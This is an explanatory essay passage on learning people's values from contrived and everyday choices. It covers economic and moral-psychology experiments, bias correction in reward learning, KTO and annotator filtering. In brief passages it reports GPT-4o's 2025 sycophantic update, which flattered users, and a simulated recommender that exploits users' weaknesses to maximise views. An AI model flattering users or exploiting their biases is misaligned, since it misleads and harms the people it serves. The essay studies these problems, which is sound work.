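Kessler and Vesterlund think much of this dispute was about the wrong question. Most experiments try to find the direction of an effect, and both sides largely agree that directions tend to carry over to other settings. For example, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Giving everyone better information about that value should reduce this problem for both students and oil executives, though probably by different amounts. The direction carries over as long as nothing about the new setting reverses the effect, but the size carries over only if the effect is also proportional to its cause and doesn't depend on anything else that differs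 between the settings.

This defence helps a value learner less than it helps an economist. Knowing the direction of a preference is enough if the learner only needs to know that people prefer saving more lives to saving fewer. But an assistant that divides Ruth's money between her savings and a charity has to know how much she cares about each, and a dictator game is a poor guide to that. In List's experiment, even the direction of the average transfer reversed when players could take as much as they could give.

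Professional skill doesn't always carry over to unfamiliar tasks either. List describes experiments in which professional bidders overpaid in an unfamiliar auction but avoided the mistake when the auction matched the kind they bid in at work. Someone who inferred the bidders' values from the unfamiliar auction might think the bidders didn't mind overpaying.

### Imagined shocks and real ones

Researchers who study moral choices often use trolley problems. In the classic case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can pull a lever to send it down another track, where it will kill one. Nobody can stage this, so almost all the evidence comes from people's answers to imagined cases.

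Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, came closer to a real dilemma. They brought 192 students one at a time into a room with a shock machine wired to two cages. After 20 seconds, the machine would give five mice a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send the shock to a single mouse in the other cage. The machine never delivered a shock, but the students didn't know that. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said what they would do.

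Of the students who only imagined the choice, 34% said they would leave the five mice to be shocked, but only 16% of those in the room did so. The students had also judged ten standard moral dilemmas. Their judgements predicted what they said they would do about imaginary mice, but not what they did in the room. The judgements did predict how uncomfortable students in the room felt and how much they doubted their decision.

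The students in the room were unsure whether the situation was real. On average they put the chance that no shock would come at 55%, though leaving out the most sceptical students didn't change the results. A bigger weakness is that a link found in one group but not the other doesn't show that the groups differ. Bostyn and Arne Roets conceded in a 2019 reply to critics that the experiment had too few people to test the difference properly.

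In a later experiment by Bostyn's team, participants could let two people receive a real, painful shock, or redirect it to a third person by walking over and pressing a button on that person's shoulder. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports that among 794 participants, answers to imagined dilemmas moderately predicted the real decisions. Bostyn describes the connection as "very modest" in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*.

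Other experiments put money at stake. Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, replaced the people on the tracks with other participants' $1 bonuses. The 301 participants had answered ordinary trolley questions four or five years earlier, and those answers helped predict whose money they destroyed. But Bénabou, Falk and Henkel (2024), in *Ends versus Means*, found that choices in a trolley game with real stakes did not predict people's choices in any of the other games that set good results against a moral rule. Answers to an imagined dilemma may therefore help predict how a person would act in a very similar situation, but show little about which moral principles she follows in general.

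In the experiment with human volunteers, participants saw the shocks delivered and then chose again. About a third switched, mostly to share the pain more evenly. The second choice differed from the first because somebody had already been hurt, but a learner that recorded only who was on which chair would treat the switch as inconsistency. Participants also gave reasons that standard dilemmas leave out. One thought the pair would suffer less because they had each other for company.

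### Forced choices between lives

The largest contrived task about moral values is probably the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. Each question showed two groups, such as an elderly couple and two children, and visitors chose which group the car would kill. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues analysed about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors most strongly favoured sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

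Visitors to the Moral Machine website had to choose which group a self-driving car should spare, so they couldn't say that age shouldn't matter. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) also let people choose to treat the two groups equally. Most people chose this option when the groups differed in personal features such as age, sex or social status, although forced choices had produced clear preferences.

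Suppose, for example, that 40% of people want cars to spare the young and 60% want cars to ignore age. If the second group has to choose and splits evenly between young and old, 70% of answers will favour the young. With β set to 1, the logistic equation would turn this into a preference of about 0.8 points for young people's lives. More data wouldn't help, because every visitor would face the same two options.

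A designer can follow the wish for equal treatment by having the car ignore age, for instance by always staying in its lane. This is possible even when the car can't stop and has to hit someone, which is how Awad and colleagues could defend the forced choice. A German government ethics commission had already recommended in 2017 that cars should not distinguish between people by age or sex in unavoidable accidents. Forced answers are better evidence of what people would accept if ignoring age were impossible, but a carmaker faces a broader question.

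### The same question ten times

Another worry about imagined moral choices is that people may answer them inconsistently. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Kyle Boerstler and colleagues asked people which of two patients should get a single available kidney. They repeated the questions in ten sessions over about two weeks, changing only the order. For the controversial pairs of patients, people changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time on average. Changes were more common when people found the decision difficult and took longer over it.

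Most surveys include each question only once. If someone chooses the younger patient in eight sessions out of ten, a single session has a 20% chance of recording the opposite answer. Asking her three times and taking the majority answer cuts the chance to 10%, and asking five times cuts it to 6%. This works only if her occasional different answers are random slips. If she finds the patients' claims about equally strong, her most common answer may mean very little, and a learner should record that she is torn.

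These results don't show that contrived questions produce less stable answers than real decisions. A transplant doctor never chooses between the same two patients ten times, so nobody knows how often she would change her mind. An artificial task at least makes the instability visible. With everyday data, a learner could easily mistake a choice that might have gone either way for a firm preference.

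### Philosophers on strange cases

Moral philosophers also have to decide which judgements to rely on. John Rawls gave special weight to "considered judgments", which people make in conditions that let them think well about justice. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he set aside judgements that people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), he had also excluded every judgement about a hypothetical case.

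These conditions can conflict. When Ruth is healthy and imagines having cancer, she is calm and has nothing to gain, but her case is hypothetical. When she has weeks to live, the case is real, but she may be terrified. Rawls was also concerned with justice, where a personal interest can distort judgement. Ruth's choice of treatment doesn't decide other people's claims, and she will have to live with the result, which is a good reason to listen to her. So a learner could reasonably discount a self-interested opinion about who should get a kidney without discounting a patient's opinion about her own kidney.

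R. M. Hare, in *Moral Thinking* (1981), distrusted intuitions about fantastic cases. He argued that people acquire their moral intuitions through upbringing and experience, and that those intuitions suit the situations people usually meet. Suppose a philosopher describes a surgeon who kills one patient to save several others, and stipulates that nobody will ever find out. A reader may still feel horrified, because her intuition developed in a world where such secrets come out and doctors who kill patients are dangerous. Hare thought such horror was valuable in ordinary life but poor evidence about the imaginary case. He still allowed strange cases in slow, critical reasoning, where people work out what follows from the stipulated facts.

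Frances Kamm defends artificial cases in *Morality, Mortality* (1993). Real cases mix many considerations, so they rarely reveal how much any one of them matters. To find out whether killing is worse than letting someone die, a philosopher can invent two cases that differ only in that respect. List defends laboratories on similar grounds, arguing that researchers can set up the exact conditions a theory describes only there.

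Shelly Kagan's *The Additive Fallacy* (1988) challenges this method's assumption that a factor which makes a difference in one pair of cases will make the same difference in others. For example, killing may be much worse than letting die when the victim is innocent, but not when the victim is attacking you. Kessler and Vesterlund make a similar point about the size of laboratory effects. A pair of artificial cases can show that a consideration matters to someone, but measuring how much it matters requires varying the other considerations too. A designer can do that far more easily with invented cases than with those that arise in everyday life.

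### What people do without thinking

Everyday behaviour has real consequences, and people mostly don't adjust it to please a researcher. But much of it is quick and automatic. In *Automating Automaticity* (2023), Amanda Agan, Diag Davenport, Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan argue that automatic behaviour is a misleading guide to what people want. Snap decisions tend to be more prejudiced than slow ones, so an algorithm that learns from them may treat its users as more prejudiced than they are or wish to be.

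In their laboratory experiment, algorithms trained on more automatic choices were indeed more biased. They then compared two of Facebook's algorithms. News Feed ranked friends' posts, which people tend to scroll through without much thought. People You May Know suggested new friends, whom people choose more carefully. News Feed favoured posts from users' own groups. For instance, White users in the United States were less likely to see posts by Black friends, and Muslim users in India were less likely to see posts by Hindu friends. The researchers detected no such bias in the friend suggestions.

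The two algorithms differ in many ways, so the Facebook comparison can't establish by itself that automatic behaviour caused the bias. The experiment used a contrived task, but it is better evidence of that because the researchers controlled how people chose. It revealed a problem that would have been very hard to isolate in everyday data.

Smitha Milli and colleagues compared behaviour with stated preferences on Twitter, now called X, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets largely by how likely users were to react to them, such as by liking or replying. The researchers showed users the tweets the algorithm had picked and the tweets they would have seen in date order, then asked which ones they wanted to see.

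Of the political tweets the algorithm selected, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% of those shown in date order. Hostility to the other political side appeared in 46% of the algorithm's political tweets and 38% of those shown in date order. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selections overall, but not its selections of political tweets. A person may reply to an insulting tweet because it made her angry, and a system that learns from replies will show her more tweets like it.

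Stated preferences have their own problems. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, users saw less anger but may also have seen more tweets that agreed with their views. And a user who tells a researcher that she wants less outrage may be trying to look reasonable, as the card dealers may have been. Her clicks and her answers are both incomplete evidence of what she wants. If she then turns down a setting that would remove the outrage, a learner has more reason to doubt her answer than her clicks alone provide.

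### Thumbs-up from ordinary users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. The company began withdrawing the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It also said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

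According to this account, the thumbs-up data was only partly to blame, since OpenAI had made several changes at once. But such data could mislead. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT about his plan to open a restaurant, and he presses thumbs-up because he is pleased to be told the plan is brilliant. If the restaurant fails a year later, he is unlikely to go back and change his rating. The rating is sincere, and he gave it while using the product for his own purposes, but before he could know whether the advice was good.

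OpenAI had also tested the update in more artificial ways before the launch. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but a small group of ordinary users who tried the update seemed to like it, and most of OpenAI's automated tests looked good. The company launched the update and later said this had been the wrong decision. In this case, people paid to examine the model noticed something that didn't show up in users' ratings.

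### Which features of a setting matter

The word "contrived" combines several features that don't always go together, and everyday settings have some of them too.

| Setting | Options missing | Do people know that someone is studying them? | Time to think | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game with giving only | Taking money | Yes | Enough for a simple choice | A few dollars |
| Mouse experiment | Sparing all the mice | Yes | 20 seconds | Shocks that students thought possible |
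| Moral Machine | Ignoring age or sex | Yes | As long as they like | None for the people shown |
| Dealers at a card show | None added or removed by a researcher | No | Short, but with years of practice | Income and reputation |
| Scrolling through a feed | Anything the algorithm didn't pick | Perhaps, but few think about it | Often a second or two | What they see next |

A missing option can make a choice very misleading evidence of what a person values, because she may have wanted the thing she couldn't choose. Examining her answer more closely won't reveal this, so a designer has to ask what she would have picked and add that option. This applies to social media feeds as much as to surveys. If a site has a button for liking a post but none for asking to see fewer posts like it, many of its likes will come from people who might have preferred the other button.

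Being watched affects people's choices mainly when they have a reason to look generous, fair or well informed. It probably has little effect on a choice between two brands of soap. Where it does have an effect, a designer can compare private and public choices, but shouldn't assume that the private ones are more genuine. A woman who gives more when her children are watching may be showing off to them, or she may be trying to be as generous as she wants them to think she is.

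More time helps if people have something to work out, or if their first reaction is one they would reject. It helps less if the decision depends on experience they don't have. The card dealers, for example, had only moments to respond to an offer, but they could draw on their experience of selling thousands of cards.

Real consequences give people a reason to take a choice seriously and reveal drawbacks that are easy to overlook when the choice is only imagined. But the consequences have to arrive soon enough to affect the choice. The man with the restaurant had a great deal at stake, but he wasn't thinking about any of it when he pressed the button.

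A designer can often add the features that a contrived task lacks. The university could show Ruth both the survival and the mortality figures, let her answer that she would want her doctor to decide, and give her a week to think. It could also invite her to put her answer in an advance directive, a document that records what treatment a patient wants if she can no longer speak for herself. Her answer could then determine how doctors treat her one day, even though the cancer in the task is imaginary.

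## Is it better to down-weight a biased choice or to model the bias?

Giving people more time, better options or real consequences only helps with choices they haven't made yet. If the data already exist, a designer who distrusts some of the choices can give them less weight, or estimate what distorted them and correct for it. Correcting for the distortion uses more of the data and can lead to conclusions that down-weighting can't. But the designer needs evidence about the distortion beyond the choice itself, and if her estimate is wrong, the system may assign high confidence to the wrong values.

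### Two leaflets

Suppose a hospital wants an AI to learn whether its heart patients prefer an operation or tablets. Ten patients read the current leaflet, which gives survival and death rates for both treatments, and seven choose the operation. Another ten read an old leaflet that gives only the death rates, and two choose the operation. The hospital treats the current leaflet as the ordinary setting, which is a normative assumption. The AI uses the logistic choice model with β = 1 to estimate how many more points the operation is worth to patients than the tablets.

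| How the AI treats the old-leaflet choices | Inferred gap in favour of the operation | Share it expects to choose the operation after the current leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them in full | −0.20 | 45% |
| Gives each one a weight of 0.25 | 0.41 | 60% |
| Sets β to 0.25 for them | 0.48 | 62% |
| Excludes them | 0.85 | 70% |
| Models a fixed shift | 0.85 | 70% |

If the AI counts every choice in full, it concludes that patients slightly prefer tablets. All the other rules favour the operation.

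The last rule adds a shift, s, for the old leaflet's influence. Patients who got the old leaflet choose the operation with probability logistic(g + s), where g is the gap. The best fit is g = 0.85 and s = −2.23.

The gap is the same as under exclusion because the AI can estimate it from the choices made after the current leaflet alone, then set the shift to whatever value fits the other ten. If 9 of the 10 patients with the old leaflet had chosen the operation, the AI would have estimated a shift of 1.35 and left the gap at 0.85. So estimating the shift from one pair of treatments is no better than excluding the suspect choices, because they don't affect the estimated gap either way.

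They would have an effect if the hospital already knew how strong the pull was. Suppose studies elsewhere had estimated it at −1.5. Fewer patients chose the operation after reading the old leaflet than the AI would expect from a pull of that size, so it would lower its estimate of the gap to 0.52. If the studies had estimated the pull at −2.23, the AI's estimate of the gap would stay at 0.85 but become more precise, by about as much as if eight more patients had read the current leaflet.

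### Why a low weight differs from a low beta

A weight of 0.25 and a β of 0.25 give similar results for the heart patients. With a weight w on the old-leaflet choices, the best estimate of the gap satisfies

$$\big(7-10\,\text{logistic}(g)\big)+w\,\big(2-10\,\text{logistic}(g)\big)=0$$

With a separate β for those choices, it satisfies

$$\big(7-10\,\text{logistic}(g)\big)+\beta\,\big(2-10\,\text{logistic}(\beta g)\big)=0$$

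Each bracket is the number of patients who chose the operation minus the number the model predicts. A low weight or a low β makes the old-leaflet patients count for less, but a low β also makes the model predict that they will choose more randomly.

This matters more for the hospital's kidney patients, who also choose between an operation and tablets. The hospital has only the old leaflet for their condition, and 4 out of 10 choose the operation.

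| How the AI treats the kidney patients' choices | Inferred gap in favour of the operation |
|---|---|
| Counts them in full | −0.41 |
| Gives each one a weight of 0.25 | −0.41 |
| Sets β to 0.25 for them | −1.62 |
| Excludes them | No estimate |
| Removes the shift found in heart patients | 1.83 |

The low weight makes the estimate less certain but doesn't change it, because it applies equally to every choice the AI has about this pair. The low β makes the inferred preference for tablets four times as strong. With a low β, the AI assumes that patients choose almost at random after reading the old leaflet, so if they still lean towards tablets, it infers that they must dislike the operation quite a lot. That reasoning is sound if the leaflet confuses people, but not if it pushes them all in the same direction.

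So a designer who lowers β to be cautious can reach a more extreme conclusion. Starting assumptions reduce this risk. If the AI first expects a gap of about zero, give or take 1 point, the estimates become −0.29 with full weight, −0.22 with the low β and −0.15 with the low weight. But when the suspect choices are the only evidence about a question and the AI has few starting assumptions, a low weight is safer than a low β.

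### Applying the correction to another choice

Once the heart patients' shift is removed, the AI predicts that 86% of the kidney patients would choose the operation after reading a complete leaflet, even though most of them chose tablets. Discounting could never produce this reversal, because giving choices less influence doesn't change which option they favour.

The correction assumes that the old leaflet puts patients off both operations equally. If the kidney operation is much less likely to kill, the leaflet's list of deaths may deter fewer people. The AI would still favour the kidney operation as long as the leaflet's effect on kidney patients was greater than 0.41 points, which is less than a fifth of its effect on heart patients. The small number of patients is a bigger problem. With ten in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the corrected gap runs from about −0.6 to 4.2. With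 100 in each group and the same percentages, it would run from about 1.1 to 2.6.

The AI also has to work out what about the old leaflet changed people's choices. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, tested how language models handle a similar ambiguity. They showed nine models a series of choices in which a value always went with a surface feature. For example, a user might always prefer an assistant that avoided harm and used formal language to one that promoted justice and used informal language. The models then had to predict whether the user would choose an informal assistant that avoided harm or a formal one that promoted justice. On average, the models predicted that the user would follow the value only 30% of the time.

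The earlier choices fit both explanations equally well, so the models' interpretation was consistent with the data. But a system with the same tendency might attribute the heart patients' choices to an incidental feature of the old leaflet, such as its length, and then apply the shift to every long leaflet. To prevent this, the hospital could test several leaflets that differ in only one respect.

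### Using a language model to spot the bias

A large dataset contains too many choices for a designer to examine one by one. Horter and colleagues therefore had a language model judge how likely it was that a cognitive bias had influenced each choice. They turned that probability, D, into a value of β:

$$\beta=\text{logistic}\big(k(\theta-D)\big)$$

θ is the threshold value of D at which β equals one half, and k controls how sharply β falls around it. In the main experiment θ was 0.40 and k was 30, so β was 0.95 for a choice with a D of 0.3 and 0.05 for one with a D of 0.5. These settings come close to either keeping or excluding each choice.

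The data came from about 29,000 test questions designed to trigger 29 kinds of bias. For each question, Horter and colleagues paired the least biased answer with the most biased answer, and simulated annotators who preferred the more biased one three times out of four. They trained a reward model on these preferences and used it to fine-tune Mistral-7B, a small open language model.

The model fine-tuned with a variable β gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the original model. Models trained on the same data with β fixed at either 0.1 or 1 were correct only about 2% of the time. Even with five biased preferences for every correct one, the model trained with a variable β was correct 53.5% of the time.

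The judge assessed the answer a person chose as well as the question. One well-known question describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the second, which can't be more likely than the first. Someone who picks the first has resisted the bias, so that answer should keep its full influence. In a smaller experiment, Horter and colleagues set β by the question alone, and accuracy was 9.4%, about the same as with a fixed β. Setting it by the answer alone gave 54.6%. The difference is large, though the experiment had only 21 test questions.

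These experiments can't show that the method recovers people's values, because the biased preferences were simulated and the questions had right answers. Every training question came with preferences in both directions. When the judge gave one of them a β near zero, the reward model mostly learned the other, so the results largely measure how well the judge recognised wrong answers. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, but by at most 1 point for the four where it was right less than 55% of the time.

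Ruth's choice between surgery and radiation has no right answer, and setting β by her answer could create a new distortion. Suppose the judge decides that heart patients who chose tablets after the old leaflet were biased, and the AI excludes those eight choices but keeps the two for the operation. That leaves 9 choices for the operation and 3 for tablets, from which the AI infers a gap of 1.10, compared with 0.85 from the current leaflet alone.

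The method can mislead even if the old leaflet has no effect. Suppose 10 patients read each leaflet, and 7 in each group chose the operation. If the AI excluded the three who chose tablets after reading the old leaflet, it would be left with 14 choices for the operation and 3 for tablets. It would then expect 82% of patients to choose the operation, when the true figure is 70%. When neither option is objectively wrong, a designer should therefore use the same β for everyone in the same situation, whatever they chose.

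### What a known bias can reveal

A person's biases can also help a learner, if it understands them. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated drivers who differed in how much they cared about speed. Drivers who planned far enough ahead all merged into traffic in much the same way, so their behavior revealed almost nothing about their preferences. Short-sighted drivers who cared a lot about speed left the road to overtake the car in front, while the other short-sighted drivers merged. A learner that knew they were short-sighted could narrow four possible sets of preferences down to about two.

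Random errors can be informative for a similar reason. A perfectly rational patient would always pick surgery, whether she valued it 0.1 points more than radiation or 3 points more. A patient whose β is 1 would pick it 52% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second, so a learner could infer how strong her preference was from enough of her choices. Chan and colleagues proved that there are decision problems in which a learner could work out a person's rewards completely from irrational behaviour but learn nothing about them from rational behaviour.

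They also simulated eight kinds of irrationality in small random decision problems. With enough data, choices made under seven of them could be more informative than perfectly rational choices, provided the learner knew exactly how the person was irrational. The exception was a bias modelled on prospect theory, so the result is less encouraging for designers worried mainly about loss aversion.

A sequence of actions can also help a learner identify the bias. Evans and colleagues applied their program for modeling temptation to two imaginary diners. Alice walks towards a vegetarian café but turns into a doughnut shop on the way. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop. Alice's route would make little sense if she had wanted doughnuts all along, and Beth's detour suggests that she expects to be tempted and doesn't want to give in. A record of only where each woman ate would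 leave out this evidence. When Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to explain such routes, the explanations involving temptation got the highest ratings.

### When the model of the bias is wrong

Chan and colleagues also simulated a learner that treated systematic biases as random errors. Its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its starting assumptions. In one example, a person heads for a small nearby reward because she doesn't plan far enough ahead to consider a larger one. A learner that assumes she considered both will infer that she values them about equally.

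The learner didn't need a perfect model to avoid this. It often did much better when it knew the kind of bias, even without knowing its strength. It still did better when it mistook one form of short-sightedness for another. Chan and colleagues used simulated people because they had no independent way to find out what real people valued, so the results don't show which bias a designer should assume for a real person.

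In simulations, estimating β from people's behavior sometimes helped a learner that had no model of their bias, but even then the learner often did much worse than one that knew the true bias. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* gave simulated people known goals, estimated β from how well they pursued them, and used that β to infer unknown goals. This worked better than setting β to 1 when people were short-sighted, but not when they were too optimistic about their chances. In a study with seven volunteers, the estimated β helped when they had to steer through a grid with slippery controls. It made little difference when they only had to say which of two routes was better, which they did almost perfectly.

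In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) showed that a small error in a model of human behaviour can, in the worst case, cause a large error in the inferred rewards. They considered people who choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any finite dataset, they proved that someone could behave almost exactly as the model predicts and still have true rewards so far from the inferred ones that the squared error is more than half the largest possible.

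But the person in the proof is very strange. She might be far more likely to press the pedal with exactly the force in the dataset than with a force only slightly different. Hong and colleagues also proved a reassuring result for people whose choices respond to rewards in a more regular way:

$$\text{average squared error in the rewards}\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\times\text{average error in the model of behaviour}$$

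The constant c is larger when the fit worsens faster as the estimated rewards move away from their best value. Halving the error in the model halves the upper limit on the error in the rewards. Roughly, the condition is that making an option better never leads someone to abandon it. For example, a person who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because the chocolate has improved. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem in which this condition fails, but their simulated biases mostly behaved as the second result predicts.

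Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing a computer game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner that assumed near-perfect play made errors when it inferred the pad's position from the players' flights. As the researchers made the learner's model more like the real players, its errors shrank.

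That is a good reason to improve models of bias, but the position of a landing pad is a fact that an experimenter can check. Both theorems also assume that a single set of rewards best explains the person's behaviour. This leaves out the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified, that opposite values can explain the same behaviour equally well.

The hospital can at least check whether its correction predicts what patients choose in the ordinary setting. It could write a complete leaflet for the kidney operation and give it to some new patients. If about 86% choose the operation, the shift from the heart patients works well for kidney patients too. If only 40% do, the hospital should stop using that shift for kidney patients. Until the hospital runs such a test, it is safer to give the old choices a low weight or exclude them.

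### Putting human biases into the training objective

Prospect theory can also guide training without correcting anyone's choices. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, used it to train language models on answers that people have marked as good or bad. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization. For each answer, it calculates a value:

$$\text{good answer: }\lambda_D\,\text{logistic}\big(b(r-z)\big)\qquad\text{bad answer: }\lambda_U\,\text{logistic}\big(b(z-r)\big)$$

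Here r measures how much more likely the model has become to give the answer since training began, and z is a reference point based on the average change across its answers. As in prospect theory, changes matter less the further they are from the reference point, and b controls how quickly their importance falls. Training adjusts the model to increase the total value. If λ_U is larger than λ_D, avoiding bad answers matters more than producing good ones, which is the equivalent of loss aversion.

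By default, the weights on good and bad answers are both set to 1, so there is no loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues usually got the best results when they gave good answers 1 to 1.5 times as much weight as bad ones, after adjusting for the number of each. They suggest that more weight on bad answers may suit tasks such as preventing toxic language.

KTO matched or beat a popular method that learns from pairs of answers, and in one comparison it raised the score on a maths test from 40.0% to 53.5%. But a maths score can't show whether the formula describes how people value answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues say the original value function, which came from gambles for money, almost certainly differs from how people judge text.

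The medical correction for loss aversion removes the bias from a patient's answers because its designers regard loss aversion as a distortion. KTO instead trains a model to give answers that would score well with someone who judges outcomes as gains and losses. Whether that is a good aim depends on whether the designer counts this way of judging as part of what people value.

KTO also discounts some feedback automatically. If someone marks an answer as good but the model has become much less likely to give it, that rating has little effect on further training. With b at its default of 0.1, an answer 50 units below the reference point has about 3% of the influence of an answer at the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues say this can protect a model from mislabelled answers, but can also prevent it from learning from examples that are hard to learn. A rare but sincere preference could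 be one of these. When people disagree about two answers, KTO with its default settings favours the majority, which the researchers acknowledge many theories of fairness would reject.

In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) added another part of prospect theory, people's tendency to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. They had no measurements of how people perceive the chances of different texts, so they assumed the pattern was the same as for money. Models that learn from their own fresh outputs usually do better than models trained on a fixed dataset, by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6 in these tests of following instructions. The adjustment closed that gap, provided the fixed data was good enough. Like KTO's results, this is evidence that the training method is useful, but not that it models human bias accurately.

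### Exploiting the biases

A system that models people's biases can exploit those biases. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a site that recommends one video a day to each of 150 users. Each video had five features that users might enjoy, such as its genre or story, and five that exploited their weaknesses, such as cliffhangers. Users were more likely to finish a video that matched both their tastes and their weaknesses, but only the match with their tastes made them better off.

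| What the system knew and tried to do | Videos watched to the end | Average benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Knew tastes and weaknesses, maximised completed views | 77% | −2.4 |
| Picked the video the user would like best | 46% | +3 |

A benefit of zero means that the user would have been equally happy doing something else. All the systems that maximised views left users worse off. A system that started with information only about users' tastes did the least harm, but it became more harmful as it learned their weaknesses. One that started with information only about their weaknesses got just as many completed views, but exploited users from the start.

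Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for an AI to know people's irrationalities than their values, and that it should learn values directly instead of inferring them from behaviour and a model of biases. In their simulation, though, the harm depended on the system's goal as well as its knowledge. Learning values directly is also difficult, because people's statements about their values can be biased.

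The hospital can use its estimate of −2.23 to correct its data, but anyone who sees the estimate can also learn from it that a leaflet listing only deaths will turn many patients away from an operation. An insurer that wanted to pay for fewer operations could use it to decide which leaflet to send. The hospital can reduce this risk by using the estimate only to analyse past choices and keeping it out of any system that advises patients or writes their leaflets. If the hospital excludes the old-leaflet choices instead, it doesn't need to calculate the estimate.

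## How do preference datasets treat doubtful judgments now?

The hospital knows which leaflet each patient read, but a company that trains a language model usually knows much less about its annotators' choices. It has the two answers, the annotator's pick and perhaps a rating of how strongly she preferred it. Because developers have so little evidence of what might have distorted a judgment, they mostly leave out judgments that look unreliable instead of correcting them. They usually consider a judgment unreliable when other people, or a model, disagree with it.

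### What developers leave out

Selection can start before labelling begins. When hiring contractors, Ouyang and colleagues favoured applicants who agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, with a rough pass mark of 75% agreement.

Developers also filter judgments after collecting them. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons, Nvidia removed possible outliers and released up to three annotators' scores for each comparison, with their written reasons. Meta trained Llama 3 (2024) on comparisons in which the annotator had marked one answer as "better" or "significantly better", and left out those with weaker preferences.

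Developers now leave much of the filtering of doubtful judgments to models. Skywork AI gathered 40 million comparisons for its Skywork-Reward-V2 models (2025) and trained on 26 million of them. People checked a small part of the data, and reward models helped decide which of the other labels to keep. However, in the OpenAI post *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that reward models can pick up accidents of labelling and unintended biases from noisy data. A developer who filters with such a model may keep the labels that share its biases.

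The Allen Institute for AI built many of the preference comparisons for Olmo 3 (2025) by pairing an answer from a large model with one from a much smaller model and labelling the large model's answer as better. Because no person judged these pairs, the data can't contain contradictory judgments from an annotator, but they also contain no direct evidence of what any person prefers.

| Step | What developers want to remove | What else they may remove |
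|---|---|---|
| Screening annotators by their agreement with researchers | Careless or confused annotators | People whose values differ from the researchers' |
| Removing outliers and split votes | Slips | Sincere minority views |
| Dropping ties and weak preferences | Comparisons that carry little information | Questions on which people are torn |
| Filtering with a reward model | Wrong labels | Preferences that are rare in the model's own training data |
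| Requiring a written reason | Answers given without thought | Preferences that are hard to put into words |

Removing outliers discounts unusual judgments by design. Screening and model filtering are meant to catch carelessness and error, but they detect both through disagreement, so they also discount unusual judgments. The other two steps don't depend on what anyone else chose, but they can still remove a disproportionate share of unusual judgments if people with unusual views are more often torn or find their reasons harder to explain.

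An agreement threshold also makes the remaining preferences look stronger. Suppose two thirds of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and three people judge each comparison. With β at 1, a reward model that learned from every judgment would score A 0.69 points higher than B. If the developer keeps only unanimous comparisons, A wins eight comparisons for every one that B wins, and the gap triples to 2.08 points. This filtering helps if the people who chose B misread the answers, but if they wanted something different, it removes most of their judgments and exaggerates how widely people prefer A.

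Outsiders can't easily check which of these is happening at the leading companies. Lambert points out that industrial work is closed, so nobody outside can measure whether a model's behaviour matches the instructions its annotators received.

### Is disagreement noise?

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, built a dataset to study disagreement instead of removing it. They had a language model generate more than 62,000 requests to an AI, ranging from harmless to clearly dangerous, and used an algorithm to select 150 of them. They asked 100 people to rate the harm in each one from 0 to 100. Nearly two thirds of the requests were borderline by design, such as one asking which objects the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm.

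Some of the disagreement was related to raters' personal traits. People who had encountered more abuse online or used social media more tended to rate requests as more harmful, while men, liberals and people with more education tended to rate them as less harmful. But these and other personal traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the researchers allowed for combinations of traits, compared with 27% for features of the requests.

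Li and colleagues argue that the small figure for traits is still a real signal, since most of the variation was bound to come from the requests. They also found that AI safety models predicted people's ratings better when tailored to individuals. This suggests that much of the disagreement isn't random, though part of the gain could come from learning that some people use higher numbers than others. Since each person rated each request only once, we can't tell from the data whether a minority rating was a firm view or a slip.

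Annotators may also disagree because they understand "helpful" differently, even if they share the same values. One may look for an informative answer, another for emotional support, and a third for practical steps.

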